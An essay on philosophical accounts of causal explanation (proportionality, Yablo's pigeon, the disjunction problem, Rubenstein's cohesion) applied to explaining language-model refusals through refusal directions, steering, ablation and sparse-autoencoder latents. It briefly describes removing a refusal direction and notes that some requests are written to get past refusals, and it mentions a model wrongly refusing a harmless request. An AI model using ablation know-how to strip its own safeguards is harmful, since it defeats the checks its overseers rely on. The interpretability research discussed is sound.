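# Single High-Level Features as Explanations of Model Behaviour, and How to Judge Their Level of Detail

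## What it means to explain a model's behaviour by a feature

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. It is needed because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people design a language model's training procedure but do not choose what the network learns from it. Much of the research therefore consists of looking for features, which are properties of the input or of the planned output that the network represents internally, such as "this request is harmful" or "the reply will be a refusal". When a model refuses a request, a researcher may explain the refusal by saying that the model's "harmful request" feature was active.

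Explanations of this kind are short and easy to follow, but it is harder to tell when they are adequate and when they are so broad that they explain very little. Philosophers of science have long argued about the same problem in terms of an explanation's grain, or level of detail, which is how finely it describes a cause or an effect. A coarse description groups cases that a fine one separates, as "animal" groups dogs and cats.

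### One refusal and three answers

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for the steps to make a nerve agent, and the assistant refuses. One explanation is that the request was harmful. A more specific one is that the user asked for a dangerous synthesis. An engineer with access to the network might explain the refusal by listing the values of a few thousand internal numbers. All three explanations can be true of the same refusal, so choosing between them means choosing a level of detail.

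The explanation "the request was harmful" is appealing because it applies to many refusals. A person who accepts it can predict that the assistant will also refuse to write a phishing email, and it matches the reason a developer would give for training the assistant to refuse. "The user asked for a dangerous synthesis" is more specific. It identifies something the user could change, for instance by asking about the history of chemical weapons treaties instead, and it would help explain a reply that mentioned toxic chemicals in particular.

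The list of numbers can be complete and still be a poor explanation. The request affects the reply only through numbers like these, so a long enough list must include the cause. But Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function, and that this description alone would be useless for explaining why the network behaved as it did in a specific context. The list has the same defect on a smaller scale. It fits one request exactly, but nobody could use it to work out which other requests the assistant would refuse.

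### How researchers find and test a feature

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Reading the numbers one at a time rarely helps, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list. They treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and they look for a direction in that space along which some feature gets stronger or weaker.

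The usual way to find a direction takes two sets of prompts, one that has the property of interest and one that lacks it:

direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

This needs little data. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, averaged over 32 prompts on each side, and *HARC* (2026) used 300.

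The direction researchers find also depends on where in the text they read the activations. According to *HARC*, the subtraction gives a refusal direction at the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply, but at the last token of the instruction it gives a different direction, which tracks harmfulness. So a feature may concern the input or the output the model is about to produce, and "harmful request" and "refusal" can refer to different directions in the same network.

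Researchers can test a direction by steering or ablation. In steering, they add the direction to the activations while the model runs, scaled by a chosen strength, and observe how the output changes. In ablation, they remove a component from the computation to see what depends on it. Millière and Buckner compare ablation to the study of brain lesions. The simplest form disables some neurons, but researchers can also erase only the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses both methods to argue that one direction governs refusal in the chat models studied. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be only one of several structures by which the model represents refusal.

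A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't choose beforehand what the latents should stand for, as they do when they look for the direction of a known property. They, or another language model, name each latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

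Many papers use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes them: a feature is a concept the model really works with, and a latent is a learned item that may or may not encode such a concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises a related confusion, in which researchers use "feature" sometimes for a thing inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for what that thing stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Here "feature" always means what is represented, and directions and latents are candidates for the thing inside the network that represents it. "The harmful-request feature was active" therefore makes two claims, that some direction or latent had a high value and that it stands for harmful requests.

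"The request was harmful" and "the harmful-request feature was active" are different explanations of a refusal. Millière and Buckner list three conditions that philosophers commonly set for representation: an activation pattern must carry information about a property, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the property. For example, a model might represent a question about how to kill a stalled computer process as harmful and refuse to answer. Only the explanation by the feature would then be true, because the request was harmless.

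### Why-questions and their contrasts

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts from the idea that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and uses an example from the philosophical literature to show how much the answer depends on emphasis, even when the event is the same. "Why did *Adam* eat the apple?" means why he ate it rather than someone else, and the answer is that nobody else was there. "Why did Adam eat the *apple*?" means why he ate that rather than something else, and the answer is that the alternative was pie and he is watching his diet.

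*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys psychological and philosophical work and concludes that people always explain why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. The thing that happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of a hiring decision, where "Why hire this candidate rather than nobody?" and "Why hire this candidate rather than that one?" have the same fact but different foils. If both candidates hold the required degree, the degree helps answer the first question but not the second. Narrowing the relevant factors in this way is useful for studying language models, because a full account of an output would run to millions of factors. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapts three existing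 interpretability methods to ask why a model chose one next word instead of another.

Whether a feature explains a refusal can depend on the foil, the alternative with which the refusal is contrasted. The harmfulness of a request is at least a sensible explanation of why a model refused rather than answered. It does not explain why the model refused with a safety warning rather than an apology, because a harmful request could have received either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how 16 models replied to the same 200 harmful prompts. Among the replies that did not comply, about 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% appealed to the model's rules and 1% to a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 4% or lower. Every model received the same prompts,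 so the harmfulness of the requests cannot account for this change. The cause must lie in the models, and their training is the obvious candidate.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates "Why P rather than Q?", about one occasion, from "Why P but Q?", about two. "Why did the model refuse this request but answer that one?" has the second form. The subtraction that yields a direction makes the same kind of comparison, between activations on two sets of prompts. Whatever differs on average between the two sets goes into the direction, whether or not the researcher intended it, so the choice of harmless prompts is part of the explanation. Joad and colleagues used one shared pool of harmless prompts for most of their directions, so any difference between two of those directions had to come from the prompts the model should refuse.

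Räz does not accept that every explanation is contrastive. If a model is simple enough, one can answer the open question "why this output?" by writing down the whole function, but that is of little use for a network with billions of parameters. Räz's other point is stronger. A foil narrows the question and may exclude what needs explaining. For example, asking what would have changed a model's decision leaves out whether this model was the right one to use. So it seems best to treat the contrast as a choice and to state it. From here on, the behaviour to be explained is an output together with its contrast.

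### A toy assistant

Real refusals are messy, so it helps to have a case where every fact about the behaviour is known. Suppose an assistant receives eight equally common kinds of request and always treats requests of the same kind in the same way.

| Kind of request | Group | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Harmful | Safety refusal |
| Fraud | Harmful | Safety refusal |
| Harassment | Harmful | Safety refusal |
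| Self-harm | Harmful | Safety refusal |
| Unknowable facts | Cannot be fulfilled | Inability reply |
| Missing attachment | Cannot be fulfilled | Inability reply |
| A recipe | Ordinary | Answer |
| A translation | Ordinary | Answer |

A safety refusal is a reply such as "I won't help with that, because it could hurt someone". An inability reply is one such as "Nobody can know that yet" or "I don't see a file". The table lists only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show whether one internal feature drives all four safety refusals or each has its own.

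The groups have real counterparts. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public training data and sorted them by whether the model should not comply or cannot. Their "cannot" categories include questions whose answer is generally unknown and requests with missing context, such as being asked to fix a program the user forgot to include. Joad and colleagues also study both safety refusals and refusals caused by limited abilities or underspecified requests. They add mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, which the toy assistant never makes.

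The toy case is also simpler than real models in other ways. Von Recum and colleagues found that no set of categories separates all refusals. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic picture has two independent reasons to refuse. The models that Li and colleagues tested complied, fully or partly, with 21% of the harmful prompts.

### Three ways to be too coarse

Suppose a researcher wants to know why the toy assistant "declines" requests. It declines six of the eight kinds, and harmfulness accounts for only four of those. Harmfulness looks like a weak or partial cause here only because "declines" covers both safety refusals and inability replies. If the researcher asks instead why the assistant gives a safety refusal rather than some other reply, harmfulness fits every case. The word "refusal" can be too broad for real models as well. Li and colleagues found that refusals of self-harm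 requests contained the most sympathy and apology and the least condemnation, so even "safety refusal" may group replies that a careful explanation should separate.

A researcher can also describe the effect well but the cause too broadly. For example, they might explain a safety refusal by saying that something was wrong with the request. That is true of every safety refusal, but it is also true of the question about unknowable facts and the request with the missing attachment. When something is wrong with the request, a safety refusal therefore follows only two times in three. Harmfulness is a better explanation because a safety refusal follows every time a request is harmful. It is harder to decide whether to go further and cite weapons, fraud and the other harms separately. Philosophers approach this question with proportionality, the requirement that a cause be neither more specific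 nor more general than its effect calls for.

In the remaining case, the researcher finds the right cause but gives it too broad a name. For example, the researcher might train a sparse autoencoder on the toy assistant, find a latent that is active only on weapons and fraud requests, and label it "harmful request" after looking at a handful of examples. This latent may well have caused the refusal of a weapons request. But anyone who relies on the label will expect the latent to be active on harassment and self-harm requests too, and a safety monitor based on it would miss half of the harmful traffic. The researcher needs to test the latent on more kinds of request and rename it, rather than describe the effect in more detail or look for a different cause.

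### Where the disagreement lies

There are four views on how detailed an explanation should be. Some people think a cause should be as general as its effect. Critics object that a broad cause such as "harmful request" may be just a list of unrelated causes. Many interpretability researchers prefer explanations in terms of the finer features they find inside the network. Pluralists, including Williams and colleagues, think the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Supporters of these views disagree about four questions: whether switching a behaviour on and off explains it, whether different refusals have the same cause, whether a formal test can pick the level of detail, and whether a feature's name matches what the feature does.

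## The view that a cause should be as general as its effect

On this view, a good explanation names a cause that is exactly as general as the behaviour it explains. The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks at a scarlet tile. "She pecked because it was red" seems a better explanation than "she pecked because it was scarlet", because someone who hears only that the tile was scarlet can't tell whether Sophie would have pecked at a crimson one. "She pecked because it was coloured" is worse still, because she would have ignored a green tile.

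The toy assistant's refusal of a weapons request has the same structure. "Weapons" corresponds to scarlet, "harmful" to red, and "something was wrong with the request" to coloured. Suppose we want to explain why the assistant gave a safety refusal rather than any other reply. Changing the weapons request to a fraud request leaves the reply as it was, whereas changing it to a request for a recipe changes the reply. So a more detailed explanation than harmfulness would be no better, because the extra detail would make no difference to the reply. This is the best argument for explaining a behaviour by one high-level feature. How far it applies to a real model depends on how closely that model behaves like the toy assistant.

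### When a cause is proportional

Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, compares several ways of making the idea exact. In the simplest, the cause suffices for the effect and nothing more general does. One can find such a cause by starting with something that suffices and making it as general as possible while it still suffices. For example, scarlet suffices for Sophie's pecking, and so does red, which is more general. Coloured is more general still but does not suffice, so the search stops at red.

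The rule sometimes favours a more specific description. Suppose a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses, but the bridge could have shifted its load safely if the bolt had given way gradually. Then "the bolt snapped" is too general, and the proportional cause is that the bolt snapped suddenly.

Yablo's definition uses a test called screening off. One cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would have pecked at a tile that was red but not scarlet, so scarlet is more specific than the pecking requires. The philosophers List and Menzies instead require that the effect occur in every relevant situation where the cause is present and in no relevant situation where it is absent.

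Whether a cause is as general as its effect depends largely on which situations are relevant. If a platform can hold 1,000 kg, a heavier load explains its collapse, even though a 1 kg bomb would also have brought it down. Similarly, harmfulness may still explain an assistant's ordinary refusals even though a developer could instruct it to refuse everything. But anyone who explains refusals by harmfulness should say which requests and settings the explanation covers.

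### A condition on causes, or a merit of explanations

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a cause is not proportional. List and Menzies, and Michael Strevens, treat proportionality as a condition on causation itself, so on their view it is false that the tile's scarlet colour caused the pecking. People often also attribute this strict view to Yablo, but Rubenstein thinks they are mistaken. Yablo also ties proportionality to causation, but he treats it as a consideration in choosing between candidate causes, one that normally favours the more proportional candidate.

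Brad Weslake and James Woodward treat proportionality as a merit that explanations can have to varying degrees. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, starts from a weak test for causation, on which one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is an idealised experiment that affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause. Replacing the scarlet tile with a blue one would have stopped Sophie from pecking, so the scarlet colour was a cause, though it explains her pecking less well than red does.

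An example from Shapiro and Sober supports the weaker view. Suppose a quantity Y depends on X so that Y is 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. On the strict view, "X was 3" is too specific to be the cause of Y's being 6, because "X was 3 or 22" would have been enough. Woodward finds it absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused the result, and this seems right. The strict view has an equally odd consequence for the toy assistant. It implies that asking about weapons did not cause the refusal, even though the user could have got an answer by asking for a recipe instead.

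According to Woodward, a causal explanation can fall short by implying a dependence that doesn't exist, as "coloured" does for Sophie, or by leaving out one that does, as "scarlet" does. Proportionality mainly concerns omissions. Among true causal claims about the same effect, Woodward recommends the ones that more fully represent what the effect depends on. The researcher has to fix the effect beforehand, because a cause that captures everything relevant to one effect may miss much that is relevant to another. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), Woodward adds that fuller representation is a reason to prefer a claim, but that other considerations can outweigh it.

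### How people choose a level of generality

Woodward also thinks that proportionality influences ordinary causal judgement, but there has been little research on this. In a short essay, *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward knew of no experiment in which people compared the claims about red and scarlet. The one relevant study Woodward cites is by Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, who don't use the word "proportionality". They propose that people think of a cause at whatever level of generality gives the largest contrast:

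contrast = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

For example, "inhaling fumes" is too broad a cause of lung cancer because it includes inhaling steam, which is harmless, and this lowers the probability of cancer given the cause. "Smoking Virginia Slims" is too narrow because smokers of other brands also get cancer, which raises the probability of cancer without the cause. The difference between the two probabilities is largest for "smoking cigarettes".

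Lien and Cheng tested the proposal on 96 undergraduates, who read a story about a gardener feeding substances to plants to make them bloom. Pictures showed each substance as a coloured shape and how many of the ten plants given it had bloomed. For half of the students, most plants bloomed if their substance had a cool colour and few did if it had a warm one. For the other half, irregular shapes worked and regular shapes did not. In the colour group, the contrast was 0.67 for warm against cool, higher than for the narrower descriptions the students could have used, which were single colours (0.52) and single shades (0.46).

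The students then sorted new substances according to what causes blooming. In one set, the new substance had an unfamiliar irregular shape. It was exactly the same colour as one old substance and shared only its irregularity with another. Of the students who had learned that shape mattered, 69% grouped it with the other irregular substance and 25% with the colour match. The results were closer in the corresponding test for colour, where 56% of the students who had learned that colour mattered sorted by the warmth of the colour and 42% chose the substance with the identical shape.

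Lien and Cheng also tested whether the broad category affects what people accept as a cause. They told the students that a friend abroad had given a new substance, warm in colour and irregular in shape, to five plants, and that four had bloomed. The friend's garden was also new, so it might have been responsible. The students then rated, from −4 to 4, whether most plants in the original garden would bloom on the same substance. Those who had learned that irregular shapes work were confident that they would. Those who had learned that warm colours don't work gave ratings close to zero for two of the three new substances and below zero for the other. Lien and Cheng left out students who had not sorted the substance as predicted, which was 21% of the shape group and 29% of the colour group. Another 20 students sorted the pictures by resemblance alone, and none began with warmth or regularity,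 so these categories were probably not visually obvious.

The experiment suggests that when the effect is fixed, many people choose the level of generality that best separates cases where it happens from cases where it doesn't. A large minority did otherwise in the harder sorting tasks. Even if everyone preferred causes at this level, those causes might not explain more. The contrast is still a useful measure for features because one can compute it from simple counts. For safety refusals by the toy assistant, "harmful" has a contrast of 1. "Weapons" has a contrast of 0.57, because three of the seven other kinds of request also get a safety refusal. "Something was wrong with the request" has a contrast of 0.67, because only four of the six kinds it covers get one.

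### Measuring the fit in bits

The contrast compares a cause with its absence. To compare descriptions that have more than two values, one can measure information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable whose values have probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Since the toy assistant declines three quarters of its requests, the entropy of "declined or answered" is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or 0.81 bits. The information that a cause carries about an effect is the amount by which knowing the cause reduces this uncertainty:

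information = H(effect) − H(effect | cause)

A description of the cause also has an entropy, which measures how much detail it contains. The table compares four ways of describing a request to the toy assistant. The last three columns show how much information each description carries about three different effects, and each column's heading gives the maximum possible.

| Description of the request | Detail (bits) | Declined or answered (0.81) | Safety refusal or another reply (1.00) | Which of the three replies (1.50) |
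|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something wrong, or ordinary | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Harmful, or not | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful, cannot be fulfilled, or ordinary | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| All eight kinds | 3.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

If the effect is whether the assistant declined or answered, the two-valued description "something wrong, or ordinary" carries all the information about it and uses 0.81 bits of detail. The three-valued description uses 1.5 bits and the eight-valued one uses 3, but neither adds information about the effect. If the effect is instead which of the three replies the assistant gave, the two-valued description loses 0.69 bits because it doesn't separate safety refusals from inability replies, while the three-valued description loses nothing.

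"Harmful or not" is the simplest complete description for safety refusals, but it is incomplete for the other two effects. So it makes no sense to ask whether "harmful request" is too coarse without saying which behaviour it is supposed to explain.

The calculation is only an illustration, since it relies on the toy assistant's equal proportions and perfect consistency. With a real model, researchers would have to estimate the probabilities from samples, and the figures would change with the mix of requests. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) discusses how to measure proportionality in general.

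### Several causes for one effect

Suppose that harmfulness is proportional to the safety refusal. The request was still about weapons, and a particular set of activations still led to the reply. Each of these detailed causes was enough for the refusal, so it can seem that the general cause, harmfulness, contributed nothing. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument and usually discuss it in connection with minds and brains. If the state of a monkey's neurons is enough to make it reach for something, it is unclear what its intention to reach contributes.

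Philosophers who make proportionality a condition on causation have a quick answer to the exclusion argument. They say the monkey would still have reached if its intention had involved slightly different neural activity, so the exact neural state is too specific to be the cause and doesn't compete with the intention. But according to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, this doesn't answer versions of the argument about what suffices for the effect rather than what causes it, because the neural state suffices whether or not it counts as a cause. McDonnell (2016) concludes that anyone who wants to protect high-level causes from exclusion should look for a defence other than proportionality.

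Woodward's version of proportionality is less vulnerable to the exclusion argument because it allows causes at several levels. A request about weapons is harmful by being about weapons, and a high value along a harmfulness direction is a fact about the activations, so the general cause does not act in addition to the detailed one. The exclusion argument is more worrying when the causes are separate, like two people each pushing a car hard enough to move it. However, allowing causes at several levels means giving up the claim that the general cause is the only real one. Defenders of the general cause then have to show that it explains the effect better than the detailed one, or at least as well.

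### The challenge from the finest causes

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality does not favour the more general cause. At the time, Woodward's definition required a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and the values of the effect. Franklin-Hall points out that a very narrow cause can meet this requirement. If the cause variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan, the match is perfect, because Sophie pecks when the tile is scarlet and doesn't when it is cyan. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore does as well as "red rather than not red".

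The obvious repair is to require the cause variable to cover all the possibilities, since "scarlet or cyan" omits crimson, green and every other colour. Franklin-Hall replies that this requirement favours causes that are too general, such as "red or tickled" if tickling also makes Sophie peck.

A fine-grained description that omits nothing would be a chart listing every shade separately, with a rule for which shades make Sophie peck. Woodward's original definition excluded the chart because it required a one-to-one match between causes and effects, and many shades lead to the same behaviour. Shapiro and Sober's example persuaded Woodward to drop this requirement and accept that the chart captures the dependence just as well as "red" does. On the revised account, proportionality permits a coarse cause without requiring one. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*,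 is not convinced that Woodward needed to make this concession. With the requirement in place, "red" is better than the chart because it draws only the distinctions that matter to the pecking.

Like the colour chart, the toy assistant's eight-valued description contains unnecessary detail. It has two more bits than "harmful, or not", which are useless for explaining safety refusals but don't make the description false or incomplete. Whether extra detail counts against an explanation depends on how much one values simplicity.

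Franklin-Hall also argues that we can answer more questions with an explanation that describes a system's inner workings than with one that treats the system as a closed box. We can use the more detailed explanation to answer every question that the simpler one answers, and also to work out what would happen if the link between cause and effect broke down. If that is right, the most detailed explanation of a refusal lets us answer more questions than "the request was harmful" does.

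Woodward's main reply is that we should compare only explanations that someone has actually produced. Perhaps fundamental physics implies how share prices will move, but nobody has derived share prices from physics, so there is no physical explanation to compare with the economic one. Woodward also mentions the physicist Richard Feynman, who in the mid-1950s did not understand why superconductivity occurs, even though he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer won a Nobel Prize for working out what superconductivity depends on. If complete explanations at the finest level are never available in practice, the best available ones are always at a higher level.

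### What is left of the reply for a neural network

This reply is much weaker for a language model whose weights the researcher has. The researcher can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. The computation from the request to the refusal is a derivation that a computer carries out in full, and Woodward accepts that someone can exhibit a derivation that no human can follow. So the finest explanation is available in this case.

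Part of the reply still holds. Woodward also requires that people be able to tell from an explanation how the effect would change if the cause changed. The activations from a weapons request show how the model arrived at one response. To learn from the same kind of record how the model would treat a fraud request, the researcher has to run the fraud request. This takes little compute, and the researcher could collect millions of requests with their activations and responses, but the collection would still not cover everything users might type. To predict the response to a new request, the researcher would have to look for what the refused requests have in common, which means using coarser descriptions again.

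Another of Woodward's arguments does not depend on anyone's ignorance. A detail is conditionally irrelevant if changing it makes no difference to the effect while the general cause is held fixed. For example, when the temperature and volume of a gas are fixed, the exact positions and speeds of its molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. The coarse explanation is then no worse than the fine one, even for someone who has both, though Woodward does not claim that it is better.

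For a neural network, researchers can test conditional irrelevance directly. They could keep the value along a harmfulness direction constant, replace the rest of the activations with those from other requests, and count how often the model switches between refusing and answering. If it almost never switches, they lose little by citing only harmfulness to explain the refusal. If it often switches, the refusal depends on something the explanation leaves out.

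The result may depend on which behaviour is being explained. Even if harmfulness determines whether the model refuses a request, the request's topic can affect the wording of the refusal. Li and colleagues, for example, found sympathetic replies to self-harm requests. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's account to cases like this, where some of the finer details matter and others don't.

Some behaviours may also have no coarse cause that works. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff use the phrase "model chaos" for a world in which the small details always matter, so that modelling a bulldozer would mean modelling its quarks. They think our world is not like this, but a trained network might be. Researchers can search data for coarse variables that leave out nothing relevant, but they may not find any. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* connects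 one such search method, causal feature learning, with Yablo's idea of proportionality.

Woodward allows a detail to count as irrelevant if it matters only in very rare cases. This is reasonable for a gas, since the exceptional arrangements of molecules hardly ever occur. But people who want dangerous instructions from an AI assistant have a reason to look for the exceptional requests, so a case that is rare among ordinary requests may not stay rare. A test on ordinary requests can support harmfulness as the explanation of ordinary refusals, but it provides little evidence about requests written to get past refusals.

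## The objection that a broad cause may be a list of unrelated causes

Suppose that Sophie the pigeon pecks at red tiles and also pecks whenever someone tickles her chin. One day she pecks at a red tile while nobody is tickling her. If the cause is the most general condition that suffices for the effect, then "the tile was red" is not the cause, because "the tile was red or someone tickled Sophie" also suffices and is more general. So proportionality seems to prefer an explanation that mentions tickling, although nobody tickled her.

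Philosophers call this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B"). It matters for explanations that cite a broad feature, such as "the request was harmful", because that feature might group several unrelated causes under one name.

### How the problem arises

Rubenstein (2024), in *Cohesive proportionality*, traces the problem to a 1998 paper by Matthew McGrath. In the simplest case, a pigeon has learned to peck at red things and at green things, and now pecks at a scarlet tile. Red suffices for the pecking, but so does "red or green", which is more general, so red no longer counts as the cause. The same argument works for any effect that can come about in more than one way, because if A and B each suffice for the effect, then "A or B" also suffices and is more general than A. Requiring a single causal law to connect the cause with the effect could block this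 step, but one would then have to say what counts as a single law.

In *Against proportionality*, Sober and Shapiro (2012) think philosophers should give up proportionality. Their example of X and Y from the previous section has the same form, since "3 or 22" is a list.

Franklin-Hall, who added the tickling to the example, argues that nearly every effect is like Sophie's pecking in having unrelated possible causes. A bat or dynamite can break a vase. Ecologists explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. If more general causes were always better, they would have to cite a list that also included floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that bury the warrens, which no ecologist does.

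Franklin-Hall argues that we cannot keep lists short by preferring stable causes, which go on producing the effect when circumstances change. Each item on a list needs its own conditions. Sophie can respond to a red tile only if there is light, for example, whereas food may need moving air to carry its smell. A list that leaves out these conditions is less stable than its items, but one can write them in, as in "a red tile in good light, or food in moving air", and so on. Nothing could then disturb the connection, but the finished description amounts to "something happened that makes Sophie peck", which is like explaining that opium makes people drowsy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

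The problem is milder if proportionality is only a merit of explanations, as Woodward thinks, because the red tile still caused the pecking. But one still has to say why the longer description isn't the better explanation. Rubenstein argues that lists don't sound odd only because the speaker usually knows which item occurred, since "its being red or green made her peck" sounds just as odd from someone who doesn't know the tile's colour. Blanchard makes an exception for general questions. If someone asks why pigeons peck, rather than why this one pecked just now, a list of the usual causes is a good answer.

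### One word for a list

Giving a list of unrelated causes a single name doesn't make it one cause. Rubenstein uses "gred" to mean red or green. "The tile was gred" contains no "or", but it covers exactly the same tiles as "the tile was red or green". Wording can also mislead in the other direction, because "red or orange" looks like a list but covers one continuous range of colours.

The measures of fit in the previous section don't detect the difference either. Suppose a fault makes the toy assistant give safety refusals to weapons, fraud, harassment and recipe requests but answer self-harm requests. Let "restricted" mean any of the four kinds it refuses. Every restricted request gets a safety refusal and no other request does, so "restricted" has a contrast of 1 and carries the full 1 bit of information about the reply, as "harmful" did for the original assistant. A perfect score shows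 that a description separates the requests that get safety refusals from the rest, but the requests it covers may have nothing else in common.

### Cohesion

Rubenstein's remedy is to consider only cohesive causes, so that the cause is the most general cohesive condition that suffices for the effect. Whether a condition is cohesive depends on how similar its cases are to one another, which Rubenstein explains by treating possibilities as points in a space. In the space of colours, each point is an exact shade, and similar shades lie close together. Scarlet is a small region inside the larger region of red. Red is cohesive because one can move from any shade of red to any other without leaving red. "Red or green" isn't cohesive because it consists of two separate regions with other colours between them. For the pigeon that pecks at both colours, one can therefore widen the cause from scarlet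 to red, but not to "red or green".

Some spaces have only a few points. Rubenstein's example is a scale of five political positions from far left to far right. "Far left or centre left" is cohesive because the two positions are neighbours, but "far left or centre" is not, because it omits the position between them. "Red or tickled" is not a region of colour space because being tickled is not a colour. A condition that draws on several spaces is cohesive only if it joins cohesive conditions with "and", as "red and round" does.

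Rubenstein also gives a formal version. One collects every combination of circumstances that leads to the effect and divides this set into the largest cohesive regions it contains. The cause is whichever region contains what actually happened. With colour and tickling as the circumstances, Sophie pecks in three of the four combinations:

| | Tickled | Not tickled |
|---|---|---|
| Red tile | Pecks | Pecks |
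| Tile of another colour | Pecks | Doesn't peck |

A region of this table is cohesive only if one can define it by a condition on colour and a separate condition on tickling. "Red" gives the top row, and "tickled" gives the left column. The three pecking cells form an L-shape, which no such pair of conditions can define. So the largest cohesive regions where Sophie always pecks are the row and the column. Since the tile was red and nobody tickled Sophie, only the row contains the actual case. The cause is therefore that the tile was red.

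Most people would want this answer, but it relies on knowing which cases are similar. Rubenstein suggests that properties are similar when they play similar roles in the regularities that a science studies. For example, red and orange things affect light and eyes in similar ways. Rubenstein does not work this out in full and calls it a research project, but scientists already rely on similarities of this kind. Neuroscientists who draw a smooth curve through a few measurements of a neuron's response to different colours assume that neighbouring colours have similar effects. Without knowing which colours were neighbours, they would have no reason to prefer that curve to any other through the same points.

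Cohesion may come in degrees, since two large regions joined by a narrow bridge are hardly a unit. Rubenstein expects some cases to have no definite answer.

### Remedies that do without cohesion

Yablo proposed balancing proportionality against naturalness, which is roughly how well a property matches a real division in the world. Rubenstein argues that a cause can be cohesive without being very natural, or very natural without being cohesive. Suppose a scale flashes whenever it holds between 1 and 2 kg, and someone puts 1.3 kg on it. Having a mass of exactly 1.3 kg is arguably more natural than having a mass in that range, because its definition is simpler, but this doesn't make the range a worse cause of the flash. Now suppose physicists discovered that red and green things, and nothing else, absorb one fundamental kind of photon and reflect another. "Red or green" would become a very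 natural property, but it would explain Sophie's pecking no better. Rubenstein thinks the relevant similarity is in colour, because Sophie's visual system responds to colours and not to kinds of photon. By the same reasoning, the similarities that matter for a language model are the ones it responds to, which need not match the categories in a developer's policy.

Blanchard's solution starts from the idea that an explanation should identify changes that would have prevented the effect. Someone who hears that Sophie pecked because the tile was red learns that changing the colour, and nothing else, would have stopped her. Someone who hears only that she pecked because the tile was red or somebody tickled her doesn't learn this, since for all they know the tickling made her peck. So the longer explanation leaves out something the shorter one includes, and there is no reason to think it better.

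Rubenstein objects that one can rewrite any cause as a list and then fault it in the same way. Suppose it is raining hard in Cambridge while Sophie looks at the tile. "The tile was red" is logically equivalent to "the tile was red and it was raining in Cambridge, or the tile was red and it was not raining hard in Cambridge". The first part is true and the second is false, just as "red" was true and "tickled" was false. Making the first part false while keeping the second false requires changing the tile's colour, which would stop the pecking. So "the tile was red" seems to combine a relevant condition with an irrelevant one, and a better explanation would mention the weather in Cambridge. The natural reply is that the two parts are artificial and not separate causes, but this reply requires a way to recognise artificial causes, which cohesion was supposed to provide.

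Sober and Shapiro would avoid the problem by treating every causal claim as a contrast. The tile's being scarlet rather than cyan made Sophie peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. On this view we prefer "red" to "scarlet" only when we have other shades of red in mind, so there is no general reason to prefer broader causes. Rubenstein replies that we usually think of crimson because it is close to scarlet. One can therefore define a proportional cause as one that makes the difference when compared with each of its nearest alternatives, and this definition again depends on similarity. A strict contrastivist could still hold that the nearest alternatives have no special status.

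### Rules for choosing variables

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald defends the strict view of proportionality without relying on similarity. McDonald proposes that the values of a variable describing a cause must be exhaustive, so that one of them always applies, and exclusive, so that no two apply at once. Whether a variable meets these rules depends on which possibilities are under consideration. For example, Franklin-Hall's "scarlet rather than cyan" is not exhaustive for tiles in general, but it would be exhaustive near a factory that makes tiles in only those two colours.

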